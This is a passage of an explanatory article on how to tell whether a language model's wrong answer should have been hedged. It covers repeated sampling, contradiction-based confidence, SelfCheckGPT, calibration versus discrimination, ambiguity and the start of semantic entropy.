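# Judging when a language model should have hedged, by sampling disagreement, semantic entropy and confidence

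## What counts as an answer that should have been hedged

People use language models to look things up, but right and wrong answers tend to come in the same fluent, assured prose, so the wording is a poor guide to which ones need checking. Researchers can measure how uncertain a model was about an answer by repeating the question and comparing the replies, reading probabilities from inside the model, or asking the model for its confidence. These measurements can help us judge whether a particular wrong answer should have come with a warning.

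Suppose a user asks what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, and the model replies "KRAS G12D", with no "I think" or "I'm not sure". The drug actually targets KRAS G12C, a different mutant of the same protein, but a reader who is not an oncologist has no reason to doubt the reply. The example comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), which describes a model that sometimes gave the right answer and sometimes this wrong one when given identical instructions.

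A wrong answer isn't enough to show that a model should have hedged. A student who repeats a misprint from a good textbook has made an error, but few people would say that she should have hedged. The sotorasib reply looks worse because the model may give a different answer if asked again, so its uncertainty could have been detected.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities:

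p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T), with the sum running over all tokens j

The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next. T is the temperature, a number the operator chooses.

Suppose a reply has got as far as "KRAS G12", and at temperature 1 the model gives "C" a probability of 0.6 and "D" a probability of 0.4 (invented numbers). If the program samples from those probabilities, about four replies in ten will say "D", the wrong target. The question is the same for every draw, and only the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, changes. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers the probability of "C" to 0.55. Lowering the temperature raises it, to 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and 0.88 at 0.2. Greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature approaches zero. It always takes the most probable token, so "D" never appears.

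Many systems also trim the list before drawing. Under top-p sampling, the program keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. With temperature 0.2 and p at 0.80, "C" reaches the threshold alone, so "D" is never drawn, just as under greedy decoding. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses this combination as one of its five decoding settings.

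So the uncertainty is in the distribution, and a single reply shows very little of it. The decoding settings can hide it completely. If the two numbers were swapped, so that "D" had 0.6, greedy decoding would return the wrong target every time, although plain sampling would give the right one in four draws out of ten. An observer who saw only the greedy output would conclude that the model was sure.

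Longer answers are harder to judge because each token changes the probabilities for the next and a model can phrase the same fact in many ways. Only differences in meaning matter, so semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before measuring their spread.

### Four conditions

An unhedged wrong answer was an avoidable failure if a usable sign of uncertainty existed when the model gave it and the task allowed a hedge.

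It is easy to judge whether an answer about a drug target is wrong, but harder when the answer has more than one reading. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", which is true if "biggest" means tallest but false if it means largest by volume. The paper suggests weighting each reading by how likely a listener is to adopt it. That seems right for hedging too, since a hedge is meant to affect what the listener ends up believing.

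An answer is unhedged when its wording gives no sign that it may be wrong. Some wordings are ambiguous. "I think the sun is bright today" may be a report about the speaker's own state or simply a claim about the sun, and Evans and colleagues lean towards the second reading unless the speaker has clearly disavowed it. Adding "I think" may therefore do little to hedge an answer. Because hedging is a matter of degree, researchers score decisiveness, which is how likely a reader would think the answer is to be true, judging by its wording alone. Abstention differs from hedging because a model that abstains declines to answer, while a hedged response still gives an answer.

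The third condition matters most. A usable sign must have been obtainable from the model at the time, without the answer key or facts that came to light later, and must have some tendency to accompany errors. For sotorasib, sampling the model's answer a few times would have been enough.

Whether an answer should have been hedged also depends on the task. A model has no room to hedge when a form accepts only one letter or a user has asked for a single word. Where there is room, hedging still has drawbacks. Evans and colleagues worry that users would ignore caveats as almost every customer ignores terms of service, but would see them far more often. They expect the irritation to push developers to use caveats sparingly, and readers do learn more from occasional caveats than from constant ones.

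### Where the conditions come from

The closest earlier concept is the negligent falsehood, which Evans and colleagues define as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The standard concerns likely falsehood because people checking a model's statements can't always know which ones are false. It also considers what the system could have recognised, because it would be unfair to penalise a claim when all the available information pointed towards its truth. A statement more than 50% likely to be true can still be unacceptable under this definition if its wording suggested much more certainty than it deserved. Evans and colleagues think the standard is achievable because a system that doesn't know something can decline to answer or note its uncertainty, which makes the potential falsehood much less severe.

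The four conditions depart from this standard on one point. Evans and colleagues judge negligence by what contemporary AI could have recognised, and explicitly disregard how capable the particular system was. Their example is an AI that sells hats and claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one band of it. The claim is negligent if almost all comparable systems would have said something more truthful, including "I don't know". The rule exists because judging each system only by its own abilities would give an unscrupulous company an incentive to deploy one that looked weak and so escape blame.

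That is a good reason if the aim is regulation, but it is less helpful for diagnosis. A comparison with other systems can show that a model should have done better, but not whether that model had a signal of uncertainty that its wording left out. A developer needs to know this because a suppressed signal is fixed by changing how the model words its answers, while a missing one is fixed by giving the model the fact or a way to look it up. The four conditions apply to the particular model, but this leaves a loophole, which is discussed below in the argument over honest mistakes.

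Holding a model to its own abilities has a precedent in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, OpenAI's model for writing programs. Under a test in the appendix, a model is "intent misaligned" if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, and is capable both of outputting A and of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. "Capable" is defined broadly to include anything that prompting, light fine-tuning or surgery on the model can bring out, so long as the technique draws on a latent ability and adds no new one.

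The accompanying experiment applies the test to Codex. The researchers wrote subtly buggy solutions to 30 programming problems, placed three solved examples before each new task, and compared Codex's output after buggy examples with its output after correct ones. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples. The gap grew with model size, and an explicit instruction to write correct code regardless of the examples closed only a little of it. Since Codex wrote better programs after good examples, it was evidently capable of doing so. There is less support for the other half of the test, that Codex could tell when the user wanted correct code. The paper assumes this on the grounds that fine-tuning would easily teach a model to detect the instruction. It also acknowledges that the prompts could have worsened the output simply by looking odd, but considers this unlikely to be a large factor because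 the training data from GitHub contains plenty of poor code.

When we apply the test to hedging, A is the hedged answer and B is the flat one. Any chat model can produce the words "I'm not sure", so the first ability is easy to establish. The judgment then depends on the second ability, which is whether the model could tell that this question, and not the one before it, called for doubt. The Codex paper could assume that ability, but we can't when judging whether a model should have hedged, because that ability is what's in dispute.

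OpenAI has said publicly that it wants its models to hedge. *Introducing the Model Spec*, the post that launched OpenAI's document on intended model behaviour, listed "Express uncertainty". The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors, along with avoiding factual and reasoning errors and giving users what they need to make their own decisions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should treat false or unsupported premises.

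The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also helps with the condition about the task. It describes a class of instructions, called guidelines, that context can implicitly override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Context can remove the need to hedge in the same way, though an ordinary factual question does not. If a user asks for a line of dialogue for a cocksure quizmaster, a confident falsehood in that line is not a failure.

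### Calibration and discrimination

People often confuse two properties that affect whether a confidence score is a usable sign of uncertainty. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. If a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are correct. Discrimination is how well the score separates correct answers from wrong ones.

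A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deciding which answers to hedge. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a score that assigns 0.6 to every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time. The score matches the model's accuracy, but because it is the same for every answer, it can't be used to pick out the ones more likely to be wrong.

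The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random correct one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Suppose six of ten answers are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A score of 0.6 for every answer ties on all 24 pairs, so its AUROC is 0.5. A score of 0.99 for each right answer and 0.98 for each wrong one is badly calibrated, because it is close to 1 for every answer when only 60% are correct. But its AUROC is 1, and hedging every answer that scores below 0.985 would catch all four errors without hedging any correct answers.

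Discrimination matters more than calibration when judging whether a single answer should have been hedged. Calibration becomes important when the model has to choose how strong a hedge to use, because a reader who sees "about 60% sure" will expect such answers to be right about 60% of the time.

### Confident errors and honest mistakes

Limited discrimination also motivates a proposal by Yona and colleagues to narrow the term "hallucination", the common name for false output from a language model. They would apply it only to confident errors, meaning incorrect information delivered without appropriate qualification, whereas the older view counts any factual error. They would call a wrong answer with a suitable hedge a hypothesis offered for consideration.

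They object to the older view because it makes a model withhold too many correct answers. If every error counts, a model that wants to avoid all errors must stay silent whenever it is uncertain. For a batch of answers that all have a well-calibrated confidence of 0.6, silence avoids the 40% that are wrong but also discards the 60% that are right. The size of this loss depends on discrimination, and in the literature they reviewed, AUROC values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. When they simulated a model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, getting errors down to 5% by abstention meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and fell below 5% only from 0.95 upwards. These are simulated data, and two scores with the same AUROC can lead to quite different losses, which is why the paper tells researchers to plot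 the whole trade-off curve. Still, at the levels of discrimination researchers report, abstention discards many correct answers that a model could give with a hedge.

A model that hedges every answer is like one that always reports a confidence of 0.6, because readers can't use its hedges to tell which answers are less certain. Yona and colleagues therefore ask that the wording match the model's intrinsic uncertainty, which they define by how consistently it would repeat an answer. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. A model can meet this requirement without being able to tell whether its answer is correct.

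They call the remaining errors, where the model really is confident, "honest mistakes", and they think only more knowledge will fix them. They still count these errors as hallucinations, but as faithful ones, because the model's words did not misrepresent its confidence. The condition about usable signs makes the same distinction between being wrong and misrepresenting confidence.

The older view, which counts errors regardless of the model's confidence, still has merit. A chemist who orders reagents for the wrong mutant loses a month whatever the reason for the model's error. Counting errors also requires no access to a model's internals and no theory of its confidence, which may be part of why the practice persists. Kim and colleagues found that only 35% of text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 defined the term as a confident or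 plausible error. In a small survey answered by 24 first authors, 23 said that the field should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so.

A more serious worry is that a model can avoid this kind of failure by becoming confident in its wrong answers. Evans and colleagues objected to honesty as the sole standard for AI for a similar reason, since a system can meet it either by telling the truth or by believing the falsehood. Suppose further training moves the model from 0.6 on the correct "C" and 0.4 on "D" to 0.99 on "D". Repeated draws would now almost always agree on the wrong answer, so an avoidable failure would become an honest mistake, and readers would be no better off. This scenario is plausible, because Yona and colleagues cite evidence that post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, makes models markedly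 more overconfident. A drop in avoidable failures is an improvement only if total errors have not risen, so reports should give both numbers.

### Does the answer vary, and can the model get it right?

Writers on the subject often run together two questions about a wrong answer. One is whether it changes when the model answers again. The other is whether the model can ever produce the right answer. They come apart, and all four combinations are possible:

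| | Some rewording brings out the right answer | No rewording does |
|---|---|---|
| **The wrong answer changes between samples** | The model wavers between right and wrong, as with sotorasib | The model invents something new each time |
| **The wrong answer stays the same** | This phrasing reliably misleads the model; another does not | The model repeats a falsehood however the question runs |

Farquhar and colleagues print an example that probably belongs in the top right cell. LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, was asked what a protein called stard10 does. Its answers included blocking the mTOR pathway, regulating the cell's skeleton and interfering with meiosis, and none matched the reference answer, that the protein transfers lipids. For the bottom left cell, Kim and colleagues borrow a human counterpart from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on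 the ark, people say two, although they know that the ark was Noah's.

Disagreement among replies is visible without an answer key, but identifying the correct reply requires one. Disagreement can therefore serve as a warning when the model answers, while we usually learn only afterwards that an error was recoverable. Recoverability still matters when judging whether the model should have hedged, because if some rewording of the question corrects an error, rewording could have shown that the answer was doubtful, even if repeated samples from the original wording all agreed.

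Two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal, use "confabulation" for different kinds of error. Farquhar and colleagues use it for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from bad data. Kim and colleagues use it for errors that the model repeats under every paraphrase, instruction and decoding setting they try, without ever expressing uncertainty. They call an error a semantic illusion if one of these changes corrects it. The Sotorasib error is thus a textbook confabulation under the first definition but a semantic illusion under the second. Farquhar and colleagues would not count a misconception that the model repeats under all these changes, whereas it is the central case for Kim and colleagues.

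A wrong answer is stable if the model repeats it in most samples, and unstable if it changes from sample to sample. An error is recoverable if some rewording of the prompt that adds no information leads to a correct answer. Whether an error counts as recoverable therefore depends on which rewordings have been tried. Kim and colleagues note that, for their own labels, testing more conditions can move an error into the recoverable group but never out of it.

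Their labels also differ from the four conditions in the treatment of expressed uncertainty. If no test condition yields the right answer but at least one leads the model to express uncertainty, they label the question as expressed uncertainty rather than hallucination. One of their instructions invites the model to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. So a model may give a false answer to the plain question without hedging, say it doesn't know when invited to, and not be counted as hallucinating. Under the four conditions this is a very clear avoidable failure, provided that the model does not also say "I don't know" to questions it can answer.

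## Asking the same question many times

Repeating a question is the simplest way to look for uncertainty, since it requires no access to the model's internals. It is harder to turn the replies into a number and to know how far to trust that number.

### Counting contradictions

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, start from the answer they want to judge and extract its claim, leaving out any hedge. "I think he was born in 1961" becomes "he was born in 1961". They put the same question to the model another k times, extract the claim from each new answer, and check each one against the original claim. Then they count:

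confidence in A = 1 − (1/k) × (number of samples that contradict A)

Here A is the judged claim, and k, the number of new answers, is 20 in the experiments. The confidence is A's sampling agreement, the share of new answers that do not contradict it. If five of the 20 contradict A, the confidence is 0.75.

A language model does the extracting and comparing. Yona and colleagues used Google's Gemini Ultra and gave it examples to follow. "Professional basketball player" does not contradict "basketball player", but "striker" does contradict "right winger" when the question is where David Beckham typically played. To check Gemini Ultra's output, they labelled 100 random cases themselves, and the scores from their labels correlated at 0.97 with the model's.

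Under their instructions, the judge counts a reply that avoids the question as "no contradiction", which can hide a model's doubt. Suppose a model gives a date, then answers "I don't know" in 15 of 20 repeats and gives the same date in the other five. The formula returns a confidence of 1, although refusing three times out of four is strong evidence of doubt. This probably mattered little in their main experiment, where models declined only about 1% of questions under the plain prompt, but the rate rose to 10% when models were prompted to convey uncertainty. Anyone judging a single answer should count the refusals separately.

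Many papers instead use the share of the most common answer, which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines as f*/n, where n is the number of samples and f* is the number that give that answer. This share describes the question as a whole. If the user received a rare answer, it doesn't measure how well the samples support that answer, whereas the contradiction formula always refers to the answer under judgment. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) makes the same distinction and recommends comparing samples with the answer actually produced when assessing one prediction.

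The two measures also differ in what they count as a match. "The early 1960s" is a different answer from "1961", so it lowers the share of the most common answer, but it does not contradict "1961", so it does not raise the contradiction count. Grouping answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, only partly removes this difference. Yona and colleagues consider a model that splits its answers about Barack Obama's birthplace between "Honolulu, Hawaii" and "Hawaii". "Hawaii" does not imply "Honolulu", so a strict test of equal meaning would give low confidence. They chose contradiction because current models often add detail that nobody asked for.

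The contradiction formula tends to give vague answers high scores. "The early 1960s" is compatible with both "1961" and "1962", although those two contradict each other. A model that answers "some time in the twentieth century" will score close to 1 on almost any modern date. This is reasonable because a vague claim is more likely to be true, but the score does not measure how useful the answer is.

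### Ten answers about a bridge

Suppose a user asks what year a town's bridge opened, and the model replies "1912". The right year is 1915, but the calculation doesn't use it. We ask ten more times and get 1912 four times, 1915 three times, 1921 twice and 1908 once.

Six of the ten contradict "1912", so its sampling agreement is 0.4. If the user had received "1915", the agreement would be 0.3, and for "1908" it would be 0.1. The share of the most common answer is 0.4 in all three cases. The correct answer scores lower here than the wrong one, since agreement measures how consistently the model gives an answer and not whether that answer is correct.

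Ten answers are a small sample. If the true agreement rate is p, meaning that a fraction p of all possible repeats would not contradict the answer, then the count from k repeats will scatter around it. The Wilson interval is a standard way of showing the scatter. For an observed share s, its limits are:

[s + z²/2k ± z × √(s(1 − s)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

For six agreeing answers out of ten, this gives an interval of about 0.31 to 0.83, so the model might give a conflicting answer most of the time or only one time in six. For the bridge, with four out of ten, the interval is about 0.17 to 0.69. If the agreement rate stays at 60%, 20 answers narrow the interval to between 0.39 and 0.78, and 100 answers still leave it at 0.50 to 0.69.

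Full agreement among sampled answers doesn't rule out occasional conflict. A model that gives a conflicting answer one time in ten will still produce 20 agreeing answers in a row about 12% of the time. An auditor therefore needs more samples to conclude that an error is stable than to conclude that it is unstable when half the answers conflict.

The interval assumes independent draws, so each repeat has to start a fresh conversation, and it doesn't account for mistakes by the judge. The share of the most common answer is also unreliable when there are few samples. With one sample it is always 1, and with two it can only be 0.5 or 1. If the bridge split reflects the model's true probabilities, two samples will match 30% of the time, giving a share of 1. This noise is acceptable in an experiment that averages over thousands of questions, but not when judging a single answer.

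### From voting to checking sentences

Researchers first used repeated sampling to get more accurate answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted models to write out their reasoning before answering, drew 40 such solutions per question and took the most common final answer. This method, which they called self-consistency, raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that solution did no better, giving 74.1% when the probability was adjusted for the solution's length and 59.9% when it was not.

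Wang and colleagues found a measure of uncertainty as a by-product of their method. They noticed that the share of solutions agreeing with the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy, and suggested using low agreement as a sign of low confidence. The method counts exact matches, so it needs final answers from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. They noted that it could extend to open text given a good way to tell whether two passages agree or contradict each other.

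*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) addresses that problem for long answers by scoring each sentence separately. If three of the eight sentences in a biography are false, a single score for the whole text would not show the reader which ones to doubt. The method draws 20 further passages from the same prompt and, in its most accurate version, asks a language model whether each passage supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If the answer is "no" for five passages and "yes" for the other 15, the sentence scores 0.25. A biography of eight sentences needs 160 of these checks.

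The test used 238 passages, mostly about people, that GPT-3 wrote in the style of Wikipedia. Annotators marked 73% of the 1,908 sentences as containing some inaccuracy. The main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a method can find most of the inaccurate sentences without flagging many accurate ones. Guessing scores 73.0, the same as the share of inaccurate sentences. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, and the average probability that GPT-3 gave to its own tokens scored 83.2. For finding accurate sentences, where guessing scores 27.0, SelfCheckGPT scored 67.1 and the average token probability scored 54.0.

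Those numbers make the method look a little better than it is, because GPT-3 had made up many of the passages entirely. Manakul and colleagues also tested whether SelfCheckGPT could find badly wrong sentences in passages that were at least partly sound. It scored 53.2, against 29.7 for guessing. That task is closer to what a user does when reading a mostly reliable answer, and the method helps much less there.

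SelfCheckGPT's test for whether other passages support a sentence can give a different result from the test for whether they contradict it. In long answers, the support test wrongly flags true details that few other samples mention, and the contradiction test misses false ones. For example, a biography may correctly mention that its subject once kept bees when none of the other 20 passages mentions bees. The support test gives that sentence the worst possible score. The contradiction test gives it full confidence, but would do the same for an invented hobby that no other passage mentions. For a short question that every sample answers, the two tests give nearly the same results.

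A single sentence can also mix true and false claims, so *FactSelfCheck* (2025) checks individual facts. Its scores can show which part of a sentence is doubtful. Combining these scores to judge whole sentences gave little improvement over SelfCheckGPT. On a second dataset, the combined scores reached 48.5 for detecting false sentences, compared with 46.9 for SelfCheckGPT, and the two methods performed comparably on the original biographies.

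A larger weakness appeared in mathematics. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025) applied versions of SelfCheckGPT to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The correlation between the method's scores and human ratings of whole passages was about 0.74 on biographies. On the AIME problems it fell to 0.17 for the version that asks a model whether the samples support each sentence, and to 0.05 for a version that uses a trained contradiction classifier. This is probably because correct solutions to the same problem can take different routes, so a valid step in one may not appear in another. When a task has a definite final answer, comparing only the answers makes more sense.

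### Choices that change the count

Temperature affects agreement directly. In the sotorasib example, lowering it from 1 to 0.2 raises the expected agreement with "C" from 0.6 to 0.88, although the model itself is unchanged. An agreement score therefore means little unless it is reported with the temperature and any trimming of the token list. Wang and colleagues found that voting helped across a range of sampling settings, but voting depends only on which answer wins, and the winner can stay the same while its margin changes a great deal.

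No sampling setting is obviously right. Manakul and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, where the draws follow the model's own probabilities, while Wang and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.7. The settings of the product a particular user had are the natural choice for finding out what that user could have seen. An auditor who wants to know what the model's distribution contained should use temperature 1 without trimming.

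*Don't Throw Away Your Beams* proposes replacing random draws with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step and returns a set of distinct, likely answers. This avoids generating the same answer repeatedly. Wang and colleagues had found beam search worse for voting because it reduced the variety of the reasoning, but short factual questions depend less on that variety. However, because beams are not random draws, counting them no longer estimates how often the model would contradict itself, and the Wilson interval doesn't apply.

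How the judged answer was generated also matters. Yona and colleagues and Manakul and colleagues both judged an answer generated without random sampling by comparing it with random samples. Such an answer is often among the most common ones, so its agreement with the samples tends to be high. A user of a chat product usually receives a random draw, which may be the "1908" that turns up one time in ten. To decide whether that reply should have been hedged, we have to judge the reply itself rather than the answer the model would have given under greedy decoding.

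A model's greedy answer can conflict with its sampled answers. Wang and colleagues give an example in which PaLM-540B was asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. It wrongly answered "yes" under greedy decoding, but correctly answered "no" in two sampled solutions. One of these stated that the most populous Albany is in New York, and the other compared the two cities' populations, using slightly inaccurate figures.

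### Reasoning models and the number of samples

In the Albany case, the answer depended on what the model wrote just before it. Reasoning models write much more before they answer, and may try and reject several candidates. This is a problem for sampling because uncertainty that would have appeared as disagreement between answers may now be settled within each response. Each additional sample also takes far more compute.

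Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested the open models gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. They used 17 sets of questions in mathematics, other sciences and the humanities, most of them multiple choice, and allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample. They generated ten answers to each question, then repeatedly drew smaller groups from those ten to estimate how well two, five or eight samples would do. They measured agreement as the share of samples that gave the most common answer, and compared it with stated confidence, the number the model gives when asked how sure it is. They also tested the simple average of the two. The table gives the AUROC for each.

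| Signal | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 5 samples | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Average of both, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Average of both, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

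Agreement improves with more samples, but most of the gain comes from the first few. Going from two to five adds about six points on the 100-point scale, while going from five to eight adds only two or three. In earlier work, Manakul and colleagues similarly reported a correlation with human rankings of 0.76 from four samples and 0.78 from 20, and Wang and colleagues advised starting with five or ten because most of the benefit comes by then. Discrimination across a whole dataset thus levels off long before the error on any single answer becomes small.

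Asking the model once for its confidence did about as well as measuring agreement between two samples in mathematics, and better in other subjects. Del and colleagues conclude that agreement does not overtake stated confidence within eight samples. This is true on average, but their results include exceptions. On law questions, agreement reached 0.668 with eight samples, while stated confidence stayed at 0.594. Agreement was also slightly ahead in physics and engineering at eight samples, and well ahead on AIME, where it scored 0.90. The AIME figure is uncertain because it comes from only 60 questions, but it suggests that comparing final answers can work on the kind of mathematics where sentence-by-sentence checking failed.

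The largest gain came from combining agreement between samples with stated confidence. Two samples with both signals beat eight samples with either one alone in all three areas. Part of the reason must be that two samples can only agree or disagree, which leaves most questions tied, and stated confidence can break the ties. The two signals also became more alike as the number of samples grew, so averaging them helped less. Changing the weights hardly mattered as long as both signals had some weight.

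Del and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-20b with long and short reasoning at matched token budgets, on mathematics, physics and psychology. With long reasoning, agreement separated right from wrong answers much less well, while stated confidence still separated them well. Matching final answers are therefore weaker evidence of correctness when they come from a reasoning model than from a model that answers quickly. It is unclear how far this applies to larger models, since the largest in the study had about 30 billion parameters. Multiple-choice questions may also understate disagreement, because they limit how answers can differ.

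### Disagreement without ignorance

A contradiction between samples usually suggests that the model does not know the fact. But answers can also differ because the question is unclear, and then "I'm not sure" is the wrong thing to say. Yona and colleagues (2026) ask for hedges that fit the source of the doubt, such as "It depends on what you meant by X" for an unclear question and "I do not recall X" for a missing fact. A model can't choose between these hedges from a single confidence score.

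Researchers usually call uncertainty "epistemic" when it comes from a lack of knowledge and "aleatoric" when it comes from the question itself. The 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues swaps the two terms, which can confuse anyone comparing results.

#### Several correct answers

A model asked ten times to name a moon of Jupiter may say Io four times, Europa three times, Ganymede twice and Callisto once. The share of the most common answer is 0.4, as it was for the bridge, but every answer is correct, so the model has no need to hedge. It should name one moon, or list several if the user seems to want more.

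*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) measured this effect, mainly with Meta's LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct. As the number of correct answers rose, accuracy increased because there were more ways to be right, but confidence fell under nearly all the methods tested, including agreement between samples. A rule that hedges whenever agreement is low would therefore hedge on some of the easier questions. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found the same shift in plots of uncertainty scores for individual answers. Correct answers scored higher on uncertainty when the question had several solutions, so their scores overlapped more with those of wrong answers.

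The contradiction formula should work better for questions with several correct answers, because "Europa" does not contradict "Io" as the name of a moon. But the judge has to notice that the question allows several answers. Yona and colleagues tried to exclude such questions from their 2024 experiments, so the results don't show whether it would. For one of their two datasets, they kept only questions with a single listed answer, and they concede that this filter may be imperfect. That dataset includes questions about who wrote or produced particular films, and a film can have two screenwriters even if the database lists one.

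#### Different levels of detail

Answers that differ only in detail, such as "Honolulu" and "Hawaii", don't need a hedge, and counting contradictions already treats them as agreeing. Differences in detail can also help identify a safer answer. In the bridge example, "1912" has an agreement of 0.4, while "the 1910s" is compatible with seven of the ten samples and "the early twentieth century" with all ten. A model whose samples disagree on the year could give the decade with a light hedge, or the broader period without one. Both answers would have been true, and either would have been enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the bridge predates the Second World War.

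#### Open-ended tasks

When a user asks for a poem or ideas for a birthday party, variety between samples is desirable, but measures built for factual questions still count it as uncertainty. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) criticizes semantic entropy for being high when a model produces a range of valid answers. The model doesn't need to hedge the poem itself. If the task includes facts, such as the date of a battle in a historical poem, an auditor can extract those claims and test each with a separate question.

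#### Ambiguous questions

Yona and colleagues give the example "When did Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone come out?" The title belongs to both a book and a film, and the film opened on different days in different places. They suggest stating the assumed meaning in the reply, such as "If you mean the global premiere date, the answer is 4 November 2001". If the possible meanings lead to very different answers, or a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should ask which one the user means.

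Measurements suggest that models often answer an ambiguous question consistently, rather than dating the book in some samples and the film in others. *Why Don't You Know?* compared uncertainty scores for ambiguous questions that models had answered with scores for questions they had got wrong, and found lower uncertainty for the ambiguous ones. Models tended to settle on one reading and keep to it, so their answers agreed. Stated confidence did better for some models, which could recognise an underspecified question without being told to look for one.

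In an example from the 2024 paper, a model was asked who produced "Right Now" and replied that Ted Templeman had produced the Van Halen song of that name. When the prompt asked for uncertainty and included examples, the model first said that several songs and projects share the title, then named two producers for the Van Halen song. The model could recognise the ambiguity, but its plain answer didn't mention it. If the user had meant a different "Right Now", counting contradictions might not have revealed the problem.

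When a question is ambiguous, how much the samples agree can be misleading. Samples may disagree because they interpret the question differently, even when the model knows the answer to each interpretation. They may also agree because they all share an interpretation the user didn't intend. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical questions, cites evidence that methods based on total uncertainty, such as self-consistency, become much less effective when the question is ambiguous.

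One remedy it describes is to have a program generate several clarified versions of the question, such as one about the book and one about the film, and compare the answers. If the answers differ between versions but agree whenever we repeat the same version, the doubt comes from the question. If the answers to a single version conflict, the model probably lacks the fact. Five clarifications with ten samples each already require 50 answers. A medical assistant has to respond quickly, so *Mind the Ambiguity* looks for a faster method.

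Another approach is to estimate whether the question is ambiguous and use that alongside the uncertainty score. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that this helps predict which answers are wrong. The method needs training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear, and the study covered only English text. When auditing a single answer, a person can often spot ambiguity instead by reading the conflicting samples and checking whether they answer the same question.

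## Semantic entropy as a measure of disagreement in meaning

Semantic entropy measures how widely the sampled answers are spread over different meanings. It doesn't depend on which answer the user received, whereas counting contradictions compares that one answer with the rest. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues published its best-known version a year later, in the paper with the sotorasib example.

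### Why entropy over wording misleads

Entropy is a standard measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p(1), p(2) and so on, then

H = −Σ p(i) log p(i), with the sum running over all outcomes i

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when n outcomes are equally likely. A fair coin has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats.

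If we apply this to a language model by treating every distinct string of words as a separate outcome, differences in wording raise the entropy even when the meaning is the same. Suppose we ask a model for the capital of France ten times and get "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "The capital of France is Paris" twice and "France's capital is Paris" once. The entropy of these strings is 1.28 nats. The ten answers about the bridge also split 4/3/2/1, so their entropy is the same, although the model named four different years there and only one city for the capital.

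Entropy over wording can't distinguish a model that phrases the same answer in many ways from one that gives answers with different meanings. The problem gets worse as answers get longer, because a full sentence has far more paraphrases than a single word.

### How the calculation works

Semantic entropy treats meanings, rather than strings, as the outcomes. The calculation has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question and record the probability that the model gave to each. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at temperature 1, with top-p at 0.9 and a further limit of the 50 most probable tokens at each step.
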